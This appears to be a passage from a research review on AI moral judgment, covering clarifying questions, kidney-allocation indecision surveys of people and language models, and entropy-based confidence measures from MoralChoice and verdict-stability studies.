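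If the user wants to know about opening a mother's letters in general, "it depends on whether she asked" is a complete answer, and a system could give answers like this without asking anything. *What Makes it Ok to Set a Fire?* (2023) provides material for such answers in a dataset of more than 1.2 million contexts and rationales that show how added facts change the acceptability of 116,000 actions.

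A classifier can be confident even when it is missing a decisive fact. Suppose nine in ten people who open a mother's letter do so without her permission, and the classifier's probability of "wrong" is 0.95 without permission and 0.05 with it. The overall probability of "wrong" is then 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86, so the classifier answers "wrong" without asking. For the one person in ten who had permission, that verdict is almost certainly mistaken. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) describes the same problem in language models, which can answer confidently by silently assuming the missing fact. A system that asks only when its confidence is low will miss these cases. To catch them, it has to compare the verdicts it would give under different answers to the question.

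### Whether language models notice what is missing

General-purpose language models can name missing facts without ClarifyDelphi's special training. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) tested this in two experiments in *Discerning What Matters*. They gave six models short moral stories and asked which features mattered, how much each mattered and why, what the person should do, and what other information might be relevant. Non-experts recruited online answered the same questions, and the researchers kept the best human response to each story. About 590 other people then compared responses in pairs and picked the better one on each of the five tasks.

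The first experiment used 12 stories from published research. The second used 12 new stories, with morally loaded words removed and irrelevant details mixed in, and it added responses from professional philosophers. The extended version of *Discerning What Matters* (2025) prints one of the new stories in full. It describes a terminally ill woman who asks for her life support to be switched off, and also mentions her blue hair, the white walls and the cold day.

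Kilov and colleagues turned the comparisons into a score β for each system, with the non-experts at 0. A system with score β beats the non-experts with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−β)), so a system scoring 0.33 wins 58% of the time and one scoring −0.35 wins 41%. A dash marks a difference too small to be statistically significant.

| Model | Spotting relevant features, published stories | Spotting relevant features, new stories | Naming missing information, published stories |
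|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | – | 0.17 |
| o1 | 0.24 | – | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.17 | −0.14 | 0.22 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | −0.35 | – |
| Llama 3.3 | – | – | 0.20 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | −0.21 | 0.16 |

On the published stories, four models beat the non-experts at spotting relevant features and none did worse. On the new stories, none did better and three did worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash also did worse at weighing the features. The reversal did not extend to spotting missing information, where Gemini 1.5 Flash alone still beat the non-experts on the new stories. The philosophers did no better than the non-experts on any task.

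The cause of the reversal is hard to identify because the second experiment changed several things at once. Its stories were new as well as cluttered, and most of its judges lived in Britain instead of North America. The models are also old, and later results are mixed. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, put unrelated emotional anecdotes before moral choices. In clear cases, unpleasant anecdotes reduced a small model's (Llama 3.2 3B) probability of following a moral rule by more than 30% on average.

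Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, tested eight newer models on 1,000 stories with and without distractions. The distractions often changed how many features a model listed, but the content of the lists stayed similar. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, asked models to write marking guides for moral dilemmas. Three leading models covered 84% to 89% of the points in guides written by philosophers, but Llama 3.2 3B also covered 81%, so a model that can list what matters will not necessarily give a steady verdict.

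Kilov and Hendy also explicitly asked the model for missing information, and only after it had recommended an action. Their experiments do not test whether a model would ask unprompted, or withhold its verdict until it had the answer. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) found that models often notice ambiguity but rarely ask about it, though they used factual questions and older models. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most of the ten models recognised many of the ambiguous ones, often 60% to 80%. When given those questions to answer, even the models most inclined to ask for clarification did so only about 5% of the time.

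Models also rarely withhold a verdict on moral stories when the prompt demands a label. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, gave four models stories from the Reddit forum with its five labels, one of which requests more information. The models gave no verdict in 0.2% of cases under one version of the prompt and 2.0% under another. When given only the story, they gave no verdict in 21% of cases, but that figure includes replies that offered advice without assigning blame.

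### Whether asking only postpones the verdict

After the user answers, the system still returns "wrong" or "acceptable", but for the letter the delay is worthwhile because confidence rises from about 0.5 to 0.95. But the answer removes only the uncertainty about the facts. If the training data contain a widely shared prejudice, it will still affect the verdict. Users can also infer from "Did she ask you to?" which answer will excuse them, and the system cannot check whether they are telling the truth.

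Not every case needs a question. Pyatkin and colleagues gave their annotators the example of trying to poison your child, where it is hard or impossible to imagine an answer that would change the judgment. If the same verdict stays above the threshold for every plausible answer, the system can give that verdict without asking.

In the scarf example, every plausible answer to a clarifying question leaves the probability of "wrong" between 0.2 and 0.8. More facts about the scarf or the friend would not settle the case, because people who agree on those facts still disagree about white lies. The system then has to abstain or choose a side.

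It is hard to tell from the model alone whether a case has reached this point. The question generator may have missed the question that matters. The model may also return 0.5 under every answer because it has learned too little about the subject to identify the relevant facts, as might happen in a case about switching off a dead friend's digital copy. A better test is to give people the full description and see whether they still disagree.

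Sometimes the decisive fact exists but nobody can find it out. If the mother has died and left no record of her wishes, the system can't learn whether she asked for the letter to be opened. It can still report that opening it was acceptable if she had asked and wrong if she had not, while abstaining on whether this act was wrong.

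## Kidney allocation: indecision in people and in language models

A person who knows every relevant fact about a case may still decline to decide it. Researchers have studied this with surveys about a hypothetical case in which two patients need a kidney but only one kidney is available. Respondents say who should get it. Some surveys also let them decline to choose, usually by flipping a coin. The researchers call this response indecision, although the people who give it may mean something more definite.

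In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) ran two such surveys with online workers in the United States. They told participants that the patient who did not get the kidney would stay on dialysis and probably die within a year. In the first survey, participants judged 15 pairs of patients, knowing only each patient's age, number of dependent children and daily alcoholic drinks before diagnosis. One group of 62 people could give the kidney to either patient or flip a coin, while another group of 60 had to pick a patient.

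| Group | Votes for majority patient | Votes for minority patient | Coin flips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip allowed (62 people) | 581 | 74 | 275 | 930 |
| Choice forced (60 people) | 751 | 149 | – | 900 |

The majority patient in a pair is the one who got more votes. Both groups had the same majority patient in all 15 pairs. When people could flip a coin, they did so in 30% of their answers.

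### Counting the coin flips

A hospital that wants software to allocate kidneys as the public would has to decide how to count coin flips. It could discard them, or it could assume that people who flip have no preference and would pick at random if they had to, so that each flip counts as half a vote for each patient. McElfresh and colleagues give an example in which X beats Y by 10 votes to 6 when everyone must choose. When people may decline, X gets 4 votes, Y gets 5 and 7 people decline, so Y wins whether the hospital discards those 7 or splits their votes evenly.

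In the real survey the winner never changed, but neither method reproduced the forced vote.

| Method | Majority patients' share |
|---|---|
| Discard the coin flips | 581 / 655 = 88.7% |
| Split them evenly | 718.5 / 930 = 77.3% |
| Force everyone to choose | 751 / 900 = 83.4% |

McElfresh and colleagues found both gaps statistically significant (p < 0.01). Their test treats the votes as independent, but each person cast 15 of them, so the p-values are somewhat too low.

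For the first group to match the forced vote, a share x of the coin flips would have to go to the majority patients, where

(581 + 275x) / 930 = 0.834, which gives x ≈ 0.71.

This assumes that the two groups, which contained different people, would have voted alike if forced to choose a patient. On the same assumption, about half of the votes that would otherwise have gone to the less popular patients went to the coin flip, compared with only a quarter of the votes for the more popular patients. People with the less popular preference may have held it less firmly or been less willing to state it.

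The figure of 71% is an average over questions that differ a great deal.

| Question | Coin flip allowed: majority, minority, coin | Choice forced: majority, minority | Share of coin flips that must go to the majority patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22, 5, 35 | 54, 6 | 97% |
| 9 | 29, 8, 25 | 43, 17 | 62% |
| 1 | 31, 5, 26 | 38, 22 | 32% |

Question 10 was the only one on which most people chose to flip a coin, yet nine in ten chose the same patient when forced to decide. The results for question 1 suggest that the people who flipped leaned towards the patient fewer people chose, but the groups are so small that the data are also compatible with an even split. The paper lists 2 coin flips for question 1, but only 26 gives the right totals.

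It is tempting to conclude that the coin flips concealed preferences. But an overall leaning of 71% does not establish that any individual would reliably have given a particular verdict if forced. Very different groups of people could produce that leaning:

- Everyone who flips has a firm preference, 71% of them for the majority patient and 29% for the minority patient.
- 42% firmly prefer the majority patient, and the rest have no preference and would pick at random.
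- Nobody has a firm preference, but everyone leans the same way and would pick the majority patient 71% of the time.

The share of respondents who chose the coin flip despite favoring one patient ranges from all of them in the first case to none in the last. The survey cannot show which case is correct, because no one answered the same question both with and without the coin-flip option.

The evidence from Question 10 is clearer. If 97% of the people who flipped would have chosen the same patient, their forced answers were highly predictable, and most of these flips would count as hidden verdicts. But people may have formed the preference only when they had to choose.

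### Five models of declining to choose

Psychologists, economists and philosophers have proposed several reasons why people decline to choose, and McElfresh and colleagues turned five of them into formulas. In each model, a person assigns patient i a utility u(i), which is higher the more the person favours giving that patient the kidney. The person then scores three responses: S₁ for choosing patient i, S₂ for choosing patient j and S₀ for flipping a coin. Random noise shifts the scores a little, and the person gives the response with the highest result. Under a standard assumption about the noise, the probability of response r is

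p(r) = e^(S_r) / (e^(S₀) + e^(S₁) + e^(S₂)).

The models differ in how they compute the scores. In the table, λ is a threshold that varies from person to person, the gap is the absolute difference between u(i) and u(j), and u_n(i) is the part of patient i's utility that comes from feature n, such as age. S₂ is S₁ with the patients swapped.

| Model | People flip a coin when | S₁ | S₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
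| Small difference | the patients are too similar | u(i) − u(j) | λ |
| Large difference | the patients are too different | u(i) − u(j) | 2 × gap − λ |
| Both undesirable | neither patient is a good enough choice | u(i) | λ |
| Both desirable | both patients are good choices | u(i) − u(j) | higher utility − λ |
| Conflict | neither patient is better in every respect | smallest value of u_n(i) − u_n(j) over the features | λ |

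(The paper contains two versions of the scores for the both-desirable model. The table uses the version from its appendix, in which a person flips, noise aside, exactly when both utilities exceed λ.)

Most researchers who study preferences assume the small-difference model. The both-desirable model draws on consumer research in which people facing two highly valued options often avoided bad feelings by not choosing. The large-difference model seems odd, since a clear difference ought to make a choice easier, and McElfresh and colleagues say they included it for completeness.

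In an invented example of the small-difference model, patient A's utility is 0.5 higher than patient B's and λ is 1. The scores are 0.5 for A, −0.5 for B and 1 for the coin, so the person chooses A 33% of the time, chooses B 12% of the time and flips the coin 55% of the time.

The paper also models what people do when they would have flipped a coin but have to choose. With probability q, they draw again from the same probabilities until they land on a patient. Otherwise they pick at random. In the example, drawing again selects A 73% of the time and picking at random selects A 50% of the time, so neither is reliable enough to count as a hidden verdict.

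But suppose the utility gap is 2 and the threshold is 3. The person still flips 73% of the time, and on drawing again would choose A 98% of the time. This person has a clear preference but considers the difference too small to decide who lives. The small-difference model therefore describes both people with a hidden verdict and people without one, so its fit to someone's answers doesn't show which kind of person they are.

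### Which model fits

In the second survey, 132 people each judged 40 random pairs with the option of flipping a coin, and another 132 did the same without that option. When comparing the models, the researchers left out the 26 people in the first group who never flipped. For everyone else, they fitted each model to 20 answers and tested it on the other 20. They assumed that a patient's utility is a weighted sum of the three features. For comparison, they included a standard choice model, a model that answers at random and a small neural network.

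| Model | People it fitted best, coin flip allowed | People it fitted best, choice forced |
|---|---|---|
| Small difference | 29 | 26 |
| Large difference | 11 | 31 |
| Both undesirable | 8 | 1 |
| Both desirable | 22 | 1 |
| Conflict | 0 | 2 |
| Standard choice model | 5 | 4 |
| Random answers | 1 | 6 |
| Neural network | 30 | 61 |
| Total | 106 | 132 |

No single model of indecision fits everyone best. The model that attributes indecision to small differences between the options best explains the answers of 29 people, but the other indecision models do better for 41. The neural network ranks first most often, but it doesn't explain why people decline to choose. When people could flip a coin instead of choosing, its predictions were slightly worse than random guessing for the median person, probably because it had memorised the 20 answers it was trained on.

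The counts make the models look more different than they are. For the median person, the both-desirable model gave the test answers an average probability of about 44%, compared with 43% for the small-difference model and 41% for the standard choice model. With margins this narrow, another 20 questions might have moved many people between rows. The study is stronger evidence that people decline for different reasons than of why any particular person declines.

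The both-desirable model fitted 22 people best when they could flip a coin, but only one person when they could not. McElfresh and colleagues suggest that either some people reason this way only when they can decline to choose, or the study's assumptions about forced choices are wrong. If people do reason differently when forced to choose, their forced answers are a poor guide to their thinking when they flipped the coin.

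### Language models that rarely flipped

In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2026, first released in 2025), Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues gave a similar task to nine language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. They took 14 pairs of patients from McElfresh and colleagues and gave each model the whole set 60 times.

When the models had to pick a patient, they usually picked the same one every time. Across the 14 pairs, 17.3% of people's votes went to the less popular patient. The equivalent figure for the models ranged from 0.2% to 6.2%. Offering the models a coin flip changed little. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the coin flip more often than the other models, but still much less often than people did.

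The models might have avoided only the coin flip, so Dickerson and colleagues tried four other ways of declining: saying that both patients deserve the kidney, that neither does, that the two are too similar, or that the model needs more information. Three of these correspond to reasons in the formulas above. Some models, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, declined more often under some wordings than others, but declining remained rare under all of them.

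A model can answer consistently and still base its choice on something irrelevant, such as the order in which the patients are described. In a test without the option of a coin flip, reversing the order of the two patients changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's preferred patient in 5 of the 14 pairs and Gemini 1.5 Pro's in 3. Almost all the changes occurred in pairs whose patients had different numbers of dependents. A coin flip would have been appropriate for the pairs that changed, because a model has little basis for choosing if its choice depends on who comes first.

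The low rate of indecision also depended partly on the set-up, in which the models could normally see their earlier answers, as a person taking the survey would remember theirs. Without that history, Gemini 1.5 Pro always flipped on two pairs of patients who differed only in how much they drank, and DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B always flipped on one such pair.

### Training models to flip like people

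Dickerson and colleagues then trained four smaller open models on people's answers from the second survey. The training data was 3,960 answers, 30 from each of the 132 people who had the option to flip a coin. They tested the models on each person's other 10 answers. The best of the four, Qwen-3-14B, predicted 45.23% of the test answers before training and 65.83% after it. A small neural network trained only on the survey data did about as well, at 66.56%.

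None of the four models flipped a coin before training, and all of them did so in a substantial share of answers afterwards. But over 60% of the trained models' coin flips were on questions where the person had chosen a patient, and they did not flip on over 75% of the questions where the person had flipped.

As with the votes in Scruples, some of this error is unavoidable. The prompt did not describe the person whose answer the model was predicting, and people differ widely in how readily they flip. Suppose, as an extreme case, that everyone flips on a random 30% of questions. A model that also flipped on a random 30% would get the overall rate right, but 70% of its flips would be on questions the person had decided, and it would miss 70% of the person's flips. The trained models' results are fairly close to this. They learned to flip sometimes, but there is little sign that they learned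 which cases people find hard.

A fairer test would compare the model's flip rate on each pair with the share of people who flip on that pair. The first survey allows this, but the second does not, because its pairs were random and varied from person to person. Flip rates in the first survey ranged from 11% on one question to 56% on another, so there is a pattern a model could learn.

### Newer models that nearly always randomize

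The nine models date from 2024 and 2025. In August 2026, three of the same researchers, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, tested newer models and found almost the opposite behaviour. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) covers 12 models in 19 configurations, since seven of the models can answer with or without extended reasoning. The models could give a kidney to Patient A, to Patient B or to one of them at random. Patient A had never harmed their own health, while Patient B had drunk heavily, smoked or used drugs, and had since stopped.

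In an earlier study of people, 67.6% gave the kidney to patient A, 3.2% gave it to patient B, and the remaining 29% or so chose at random. Most model configurations chose at random in nearly every answer. Models using extended reasoning picked patient A 9.4% of the time, compared with 24.7% for models without it. One of the exceptions, Llama 4 Scout, almost always picked A and never chose at random.

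Hosseini and colleagues argue that these models, which appear far more indecisive than people, have decided that patient B's past should not count. They asked both models and people whether it would be unfair to base the decision on that past. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 7 meant strong agreement, the models averaged 5.6 and people 3.9. The models held patient B about as responsible for the harmful behaviour as people did. Some models rated B highly responsible and still randomized. In most of their written responses, they acknowledged the responsibility but set it aside for the sake of fairness or equal treatment.

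How often models randomized also depended on morally relevant facts. Models without extended reasoning gave the kidney to patient A 37.4% of the time when patient B had known the risks, but only 12.6% of the time when B had no way of knowing them. One Claude model always randomized when allocating kidneys or lung cancer treatment, but in 85% of trials it gave a hip replacement to the patient who had never smoked. Smoking makes recovery from hip surgery harder, so there is a reason to consider it apart from blame. A simple inability to choose would not explain this pattern well.

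The researchers also changed the wording of the third option. Models chose it 79.3% of the time when it was worded "decide randomly", 77.8% for "leave it to chance", 73.5% for "flip a coin" and 59.1% for "decline to choose". Hosseini and colleagues interpret the lower rate for "decline to choose" as a sign that the models choose the third option to give both patients an equal chance, not to avoid deciding. That explains the drop, but 59.1% is still a majority. Many of the same models would apparently decline even when declining gives neither patient a chance of the kidney, so fairness cannot be the whole explanation.

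It is unclear how much of the change since the earlier study comes from the models and how much from the scenario. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that the scenario is responsible. Their two patients differ only in patient B's past, which they stipulate does not affect the medical outcome. In the earlier pairs, patients also differed in age and dependents, and a model could treat drinking as a sign that the transplant would do less good. Running the newer models on the original 14 pairs would separate the two explanations.

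Newer models do not seem to have become more hesitant in general. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that older models such as Llama 2 often gave middling probabilities to the two actions in a moral scenario, while larger and newer ones such as GPT-5.1 put nearly all the probability on one. It suggests that training on human preferences penalizes noncommittal answers. This fits the kidney results if choosing at random is itself a firm answer.

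Newer models also give definite answers when the information does not determine one. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) gave four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a person's ranking of single items and asked which of two bundles that person would prefer. In some cases neither bundle was better item by item, so the ranking did not determine an answer. The conflict model predicts a coin flip in such cases, but the four models nearly always chose the bundle with the best single item, even when it contained only that item and the other contained 20. Adding a "not enough information" option to questions of this kind helped on some tasks, but it also led Claude 4.5 Sonnet to choose that option when the answer was available. These questions were not moral ones, and they have correct answers, so mistakes are easier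 to establish than in kidney allocation.

### What a coin flip can mean

A survey records the same response from everyone who chooses to flip a coin, whatever their reason, so learning the reasons requires asking people. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans about kidney allocation and had them think aloud while choosing between patients. The interviewers did not offer a coin flip, so the interviews cannot show why anyone would choose one, but they do show what makes people hesitate.

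Some participants saw a tie between the patients. One added up points for each patient and struggled when the totals came out equal. Another said that the positives and negatives seemed to cancel out, and then chose whoever had waited longest. Philosophers usually discuss coin flips for ties like these, where the reasons for each option are equally strong, and many consider flipping a coin reasonable. A person who sees a tie has finished judging and is, in Dreier's terms, indifferent rather than undecided.

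But exact ties cannot explain most of the coin flips. McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. People overwhelmingly chose the lighter drinker when forced to choose, but most flipped a coin when they could. If people had thought the patients equal, the forced choices should have split about evenly. They seem to have seen a difference and thought it too small to decide who gets the kidney. That is a definite moral view, but people cannot express it when forced to choose. McElfresh and colleagues note that a system trained on the forced answers could become biased against people who drink slightly more than others.

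Other interviewees came closer to withholding judgment. Six of the 20 were unsure of their decisions, and four wanted more information, which they said might change their choice. Four changed their minds during the interview about things such as whether dependents should count. Keswani and colleagues had picked two of the pairs because people in an earlier study often answered them differently on different occasions. A coin flip would be a fairly accurate way for someone this undecided to report their judgment.

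One interview also shows how a forced answer can come about. A participant had to choose between a patient who would gain 10 years of life and had a dependent, and another who would gain 20 years and had none. The participant called the choice really difficult and, "in a spot of indecisiveness", went by the number of years. Anyone who saw only the final answer would think the participant had judged years of life to matter more than dependents, but the participant may only have needed a way to finish the question.

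Avoiding responsibility is the reason for flipping that best fits the idea of a hidden verdict, because a person can know which patient they favour and still not want to be the one who chooses. Research in moral psychology has found that people often don't want to "play god" and would rather someone or something else decided. One of Keswani and colleagues' participants liked the idea of a computer doing "the cold math", since they could then follow its answer without guilt. Another made a choice and said they wouldn't sleep well after it. McElfresh and colleagues think that people sometimes flip mainly to avoid a difficult decision, and perhaps also personal responsibility for it.

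Choosing to flip a coin can also be a moral judgment, as it seems to be for many of the newer language models. Someone may think that a small difference in drinking, or a patient's past mistakes, should not decide who lives, and that both patients should have an equal chance. This person is sure what to do, even if they slightly prefer one patient. McElfresh and colleagues mention this interpretation, but their survey cannot distinguish it from the others.

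These motives can also combine, as when a person sees a small difference, feels that it should not matter and is relieved not to choose. The interviews had 20 participants and did not offer a coin flip, so they can't be used to estimate how common each motive is. A survey could give a better estimate by replacing the single coin-flip option with several, such as "they have equal claims", "I can't decide", "chance would be fairest" and "someone else should choose". If a classifier is trained to abstain using only coin-flip data, all of these responses fall under one label. It could learn to predict when people flip without learning whether they had reached a verdict.

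## MoralChoice and verdict stability: confidence measured by repeated questions

When a survey about kidney patients doesn't offer a coin flip as an answer, a language model has to pick a patient, and its uncertainty can show only in whether it picks the same patient when asked again. Researchers use this consistency to estimate the model's confidence. Delphi's developers could read a probability for each class, but companies that sell access to large models often don't disclose word probabilities. Outsiders can still ask the same question many times and count the answers.

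### From repeated answers to a confidence score

Suppose a developer asks a model ten times whether to tell a friend a comforting lie. The replies differ in wording, so a program maps each one to an action. For example, "A" and "I would tell the lie" both count as telling it. The share of replies that choose an action estimates the probability that the model chooses it. The entropy H of these shares, calculated as in ClarifyDelphi's reward, gives a single measure of uncertainty.

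If the model picks the lie in nine of ten replies and honesty in one, H = −(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) = 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.47. If it picks each action five times, H = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, the highest value possible with two actions. If it picks the same action all ten times, H = 0.

With two actions, a threshold on entropy is equivalent to a threshold on confidence. An 8–2 split has an entropy of 0.72, so abstaining above 0.72 means abstaining when the leading action has a share below 0.8. With three or more verdicts, the two measures can rank cases differently. The leading verdict has a larger share in a split of 0.65, 0.175 and 0.175 than in a split of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, but the first split also has higher entropy (1.28 against 0.97).

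The score also depends on how the developer collects the answers. A model that chooses the lie 80% of the time would give identical answers in 33% of tests with five repeats and 11% of tests with ten, so an entropy of zero after a few repeats is weak evidence of certainty. Temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, matters even more. If a model that answers in one word chooses the lie 70% of the time at a temperature of 1, it will choose it 89% of the time at 0.4. Its entropy falls from 0.88 to 0.49, so if it is set to abstain above 0.72, it will abstain at the higher temperature and answer at the lower one.

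*Second Guess* (2026), which tests small language models on non-moral multiple-choice questions, includes a method with a relative threshold instead of a fixed one. It abstains when entropy is more than one standard deviation above the average. This threshold adapts to the temperature, but it only picks out questions on which a model's answers vary more than usual. A model that is confidently wrong about most questions would still answer most of them.

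### MoralChoice

The best-known use of this method on moral questions is the MoralChoice survey. In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) gave it to 28 language models from seven organisations, ranging from an 80-million-parameter version of Google's Flan-T5 to GPT-4. Each scenario describes a situation and offers two actions. In 687 low-ambiguity scenarios, one action is clearly better, such as slowing down for a pedestrian instead of hitting them. In 680 high-ambiguity scenarios, there are objections to both actions, as when a terminally ill mother asks her child to help her die.

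The "clear" and "ambiguous" labels rest on different evidence. GPT-4 wrote the clear scenarios, and three annotators judged whether one action was clearly preferable. For the ambiguous ones, the researchers wrote 100 examples by hand, used an older OpenAI model to generate 2,000 more and removed the poor ones. Annotators recorded which moral rules each action broke, but nobody asked them which action was better. The "ambiguous" label therefore describes how the researchers designed a scenario, not how much people disagreed about it, which Scruples does record. In one ambiguous scenario, the choice is whether to pay a friend to help with a final paper after he has completed several for other students. A model may consistently reject this option because the case is fairly clear.

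Scherrer and colleagues presented every scenario in six forms, using three question templates with the two actions in both orders. The model chooses A or B in one template, repeats its preferred action in another, and answers yes or no in the third to whether it prefers one action to the other. The models answered each form ten times for ambiguous scenarios and five times for clear ones, at a temperature of 1.

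The probability of choosing an action under one form is its action likelihood, and the average over the six forms is its marginal action likelihood. The entropy of that average, the marginal action entropy, splits exactly into two parts:

marginal entropy = average entropy within a form + inconsistency between forms.

The researchers measure the inconsistency with the Jensen–Shannon divergence used in ClarifyDelphi's reward, extended here to six distributions. They report 1 minus this divergence as "question-form consistency". Four invented models show why the split matters.

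| Share choosing the comforting lie | Marginal entropy | Entropy within a form | Inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% under all six forms | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 100% under three forms, 0% under three | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 90% under three forms, 10% under three | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 90% under all six forms | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

A model that always picks the first action listed belongs in the second row. A developer who repeated only one form of the question would see no uncertainty in its answers.

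The researchers also removed abstentions from the survey. Some models replied that they could not make the decision, so the researchers added an instruction not to begin answers with "As an AI language model" or "I cannot". They discarded any answers that were still invalid, and if a model gave no valid answer to a question form, they recorded a likelihood of 0.5. A model that always declined would therefore look the same as one that chose each action half the time.

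### Which models were certain

On the clear scenarios, most models reliably chose the action that the annotators preferred. The exceptions were among the smallest models. Three small OpenAI models were certain within each question form but changed their answers between forms, while small models from Google and BigScience, an open research project, gave mixed answers within every form. A few clear scenarios also produced confident mistakes. At least seven of the 28 models gave a probability of 75% or more to faking a foul in basketball, and at least seven did so for dealing oneself better cards from the bottom of the deck. An entropy threshold of 0.72 would have withheld only those answers with a probability below 80%.

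On the ambiguous scenarios, most models were uncertain, as the researchers had expected. Seven were not, six of them proprietary. The marginal entropy of these seven averaged 0.7, equivalent to a split of about 80 to 20. GPT-4, two versions of Anthropic's Claude and Google's PaLM 2 also made similar choices, with a correlation of at least 0.75 between any two of them. All four refused to help the dying mother end her life and chose to continue a revolution in which some people would die and many would be freed. The correlation between their choices and those of the open models in the comparison was never above 0.28.

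Scherrer and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences produced the shared views, but they did not test this. The companies may have used similar data or guidelines. If so, their models' answers are not independent, and agreement between them is poor evidence that the preferred action is right.

The general finding of uncertainty mostly no longer holds for newer models, which put nearly all their probability on one action in a moral scenario. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* adds that most models lean towards following rules, usually giving the rule-breaking action a probability below 0.25. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) applied MoralChoice's entropy measure to four newer models, with six repeats per scenario, and found them generally consistent, though OpenAI's o3 varied the most.

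### Whether entropy predicts changed verdicts

If a model's repeated answers agree, a user might expect the verdict to stay the same after small changes to the story. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested this with 2,939 dilemmas posted in early 2025 on the Reddit forum from which Scruples was drawn. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each dilemma in up to 11 ways, which fall into three families. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B then judged the originals and the rewrites, making about 129,000 judgments.

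| Change to the text | Example | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | adding a sentence about the weather | 7.5% |
| Persuasion | adding "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" | 10.8% |
| Point of view | retelling the story in the third person | 24.3% |

Even when the text was unchanged, the models disagreed with their own earlier verdicts 4% to 13% of the time, so the surface edits had little effect beyond this noise. The point-of-view edits had a clear effect, but part of it may come from the changed question, because the researchers also replaced the forum's labels with more neutral ones when they retold a story. A persuasive sentence can also be evidence. For example, a sensible judge might take into account that most of the narrator's friends think he overreacted.

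Some of the changes are harder to defend. One narrator had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which makes her anxious. When the rewrite replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him. Verdicts that nobody was at fault, which amount to permission, changed more often than any other kind in the study, with 54.0% changing across the rewrites.

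To see whether entropy gave any warning, the researchers took 200 dilemmas and had each model judge the original text 15 times at a temperature of 0.4. They computed entropy from 14 of the verdicts, scaled so that an even split between the five labels scores 1, and used the remaining verdict as the baseline for counting changes. Entropy correlated with the rate of later changes at r = 0.23 for GPT-4.1 and up to r = 0.49 for DeepSeek. (The paper's abstract gives a higher range for the relationship, 0.37 to 0.71.)

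Squaring these correlations shows that a linear prediction from entropy explains about 5% of the variation in fragility between dilemmas for GPT-4.1 and 24% for DeepSeek. The true relationship may be somewhat stronger, since 11 rewrites give only a rough estimate of how fragile a verdict is. But GPT-4.1 must have returned the same verdict all 15 times on more than 70% of the dilemmas, because its average entropy was 0.043 and a single dissenting verdict in 15 already gives 0.15. Those dilemmas all have zero entropy, so a threshold cannot separate them, and more rewrites would not change that.

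The study's fitted curves allow an estimate of what an entropy threshold would achieve. They predict that 15% to 25% of verdicts change at an entropy of 0.05, depending on the model, and 35% to 55% at 0.4. If 10 of 100 dilemmas have the higher entropy and 90 have the lower, the midpoints of these ranges imply that rewriting each dilemma once would change about 4.5 verdicts in the high-entropy group and 18 in the low-entropy group. Abstaining on the 10 high-entropy dilemmas would lower the rate of change among answered dilemmas only from 22.5% to 20%. It would withhold a fifth of the verdicts that change, but more than half of the withheld verdicts would have stayed the same.

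Entropy is useful for choosing which cases to send to a person first, since a high-entropy verdict is about twice as likely to change. It gives much less assurance about the remaining verdicts. Calibration concerns agreement with human judgments, which even a perfect predictor of stability would not predict, because a verdict can stay the same through every rewrite and still differ from the reference label.

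A developer could learn more from the same number of queries by varying the text between repeats, as MoralChoice does, but the choice of variations matters. On 37.9% of the dilemmas, verdicts stayed the same after surface edits but differed when the point of view changed.

### Irrelevant anecdotes in clear and ambiguous cases

Shaw and colleagues, whose distracting anecdotes we discussed with ClarifyDelphi, used scenarios from MoralChoice. They put a short text before each one, such as a pleasant breakfast, an evening brushing tangled hair, or a drunk man grabbing your sleeve at a station. Where one action followed a moral rule and the other broke it, they measured the probability the model gave to the action that followed the rule. They read this directly from the model's output probabilities instead of repeating the question.

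| Model | Clear scenarios, no anecdote | Clear scenarios, unpleasant anecdote | Ambiguous scenarios, no anecdote | Ambiguous scenarios, unpleasant anecdote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.2% | 66.5% | 56.1% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 98.0% | 86.1% | 63.9% | 61.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.6% | 95.8% | 63.8% | 62.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 98.8% | 70.9% | 70.0% |

The largest falls occurred in the clear scenarios, where the models had been most confident. Llama's average of 96.2% implies an average entropy of at most 0.23, so nearly all its answers would have passed most thresholds. This doesn't establish that verdicts in ambiguous scenarios are more stable, because an anecdote can do little except lower the probability in a clear scenario, whereas in ambiguous ones it can raise some probabilities and lower others, and these changes can offset each other in the average.

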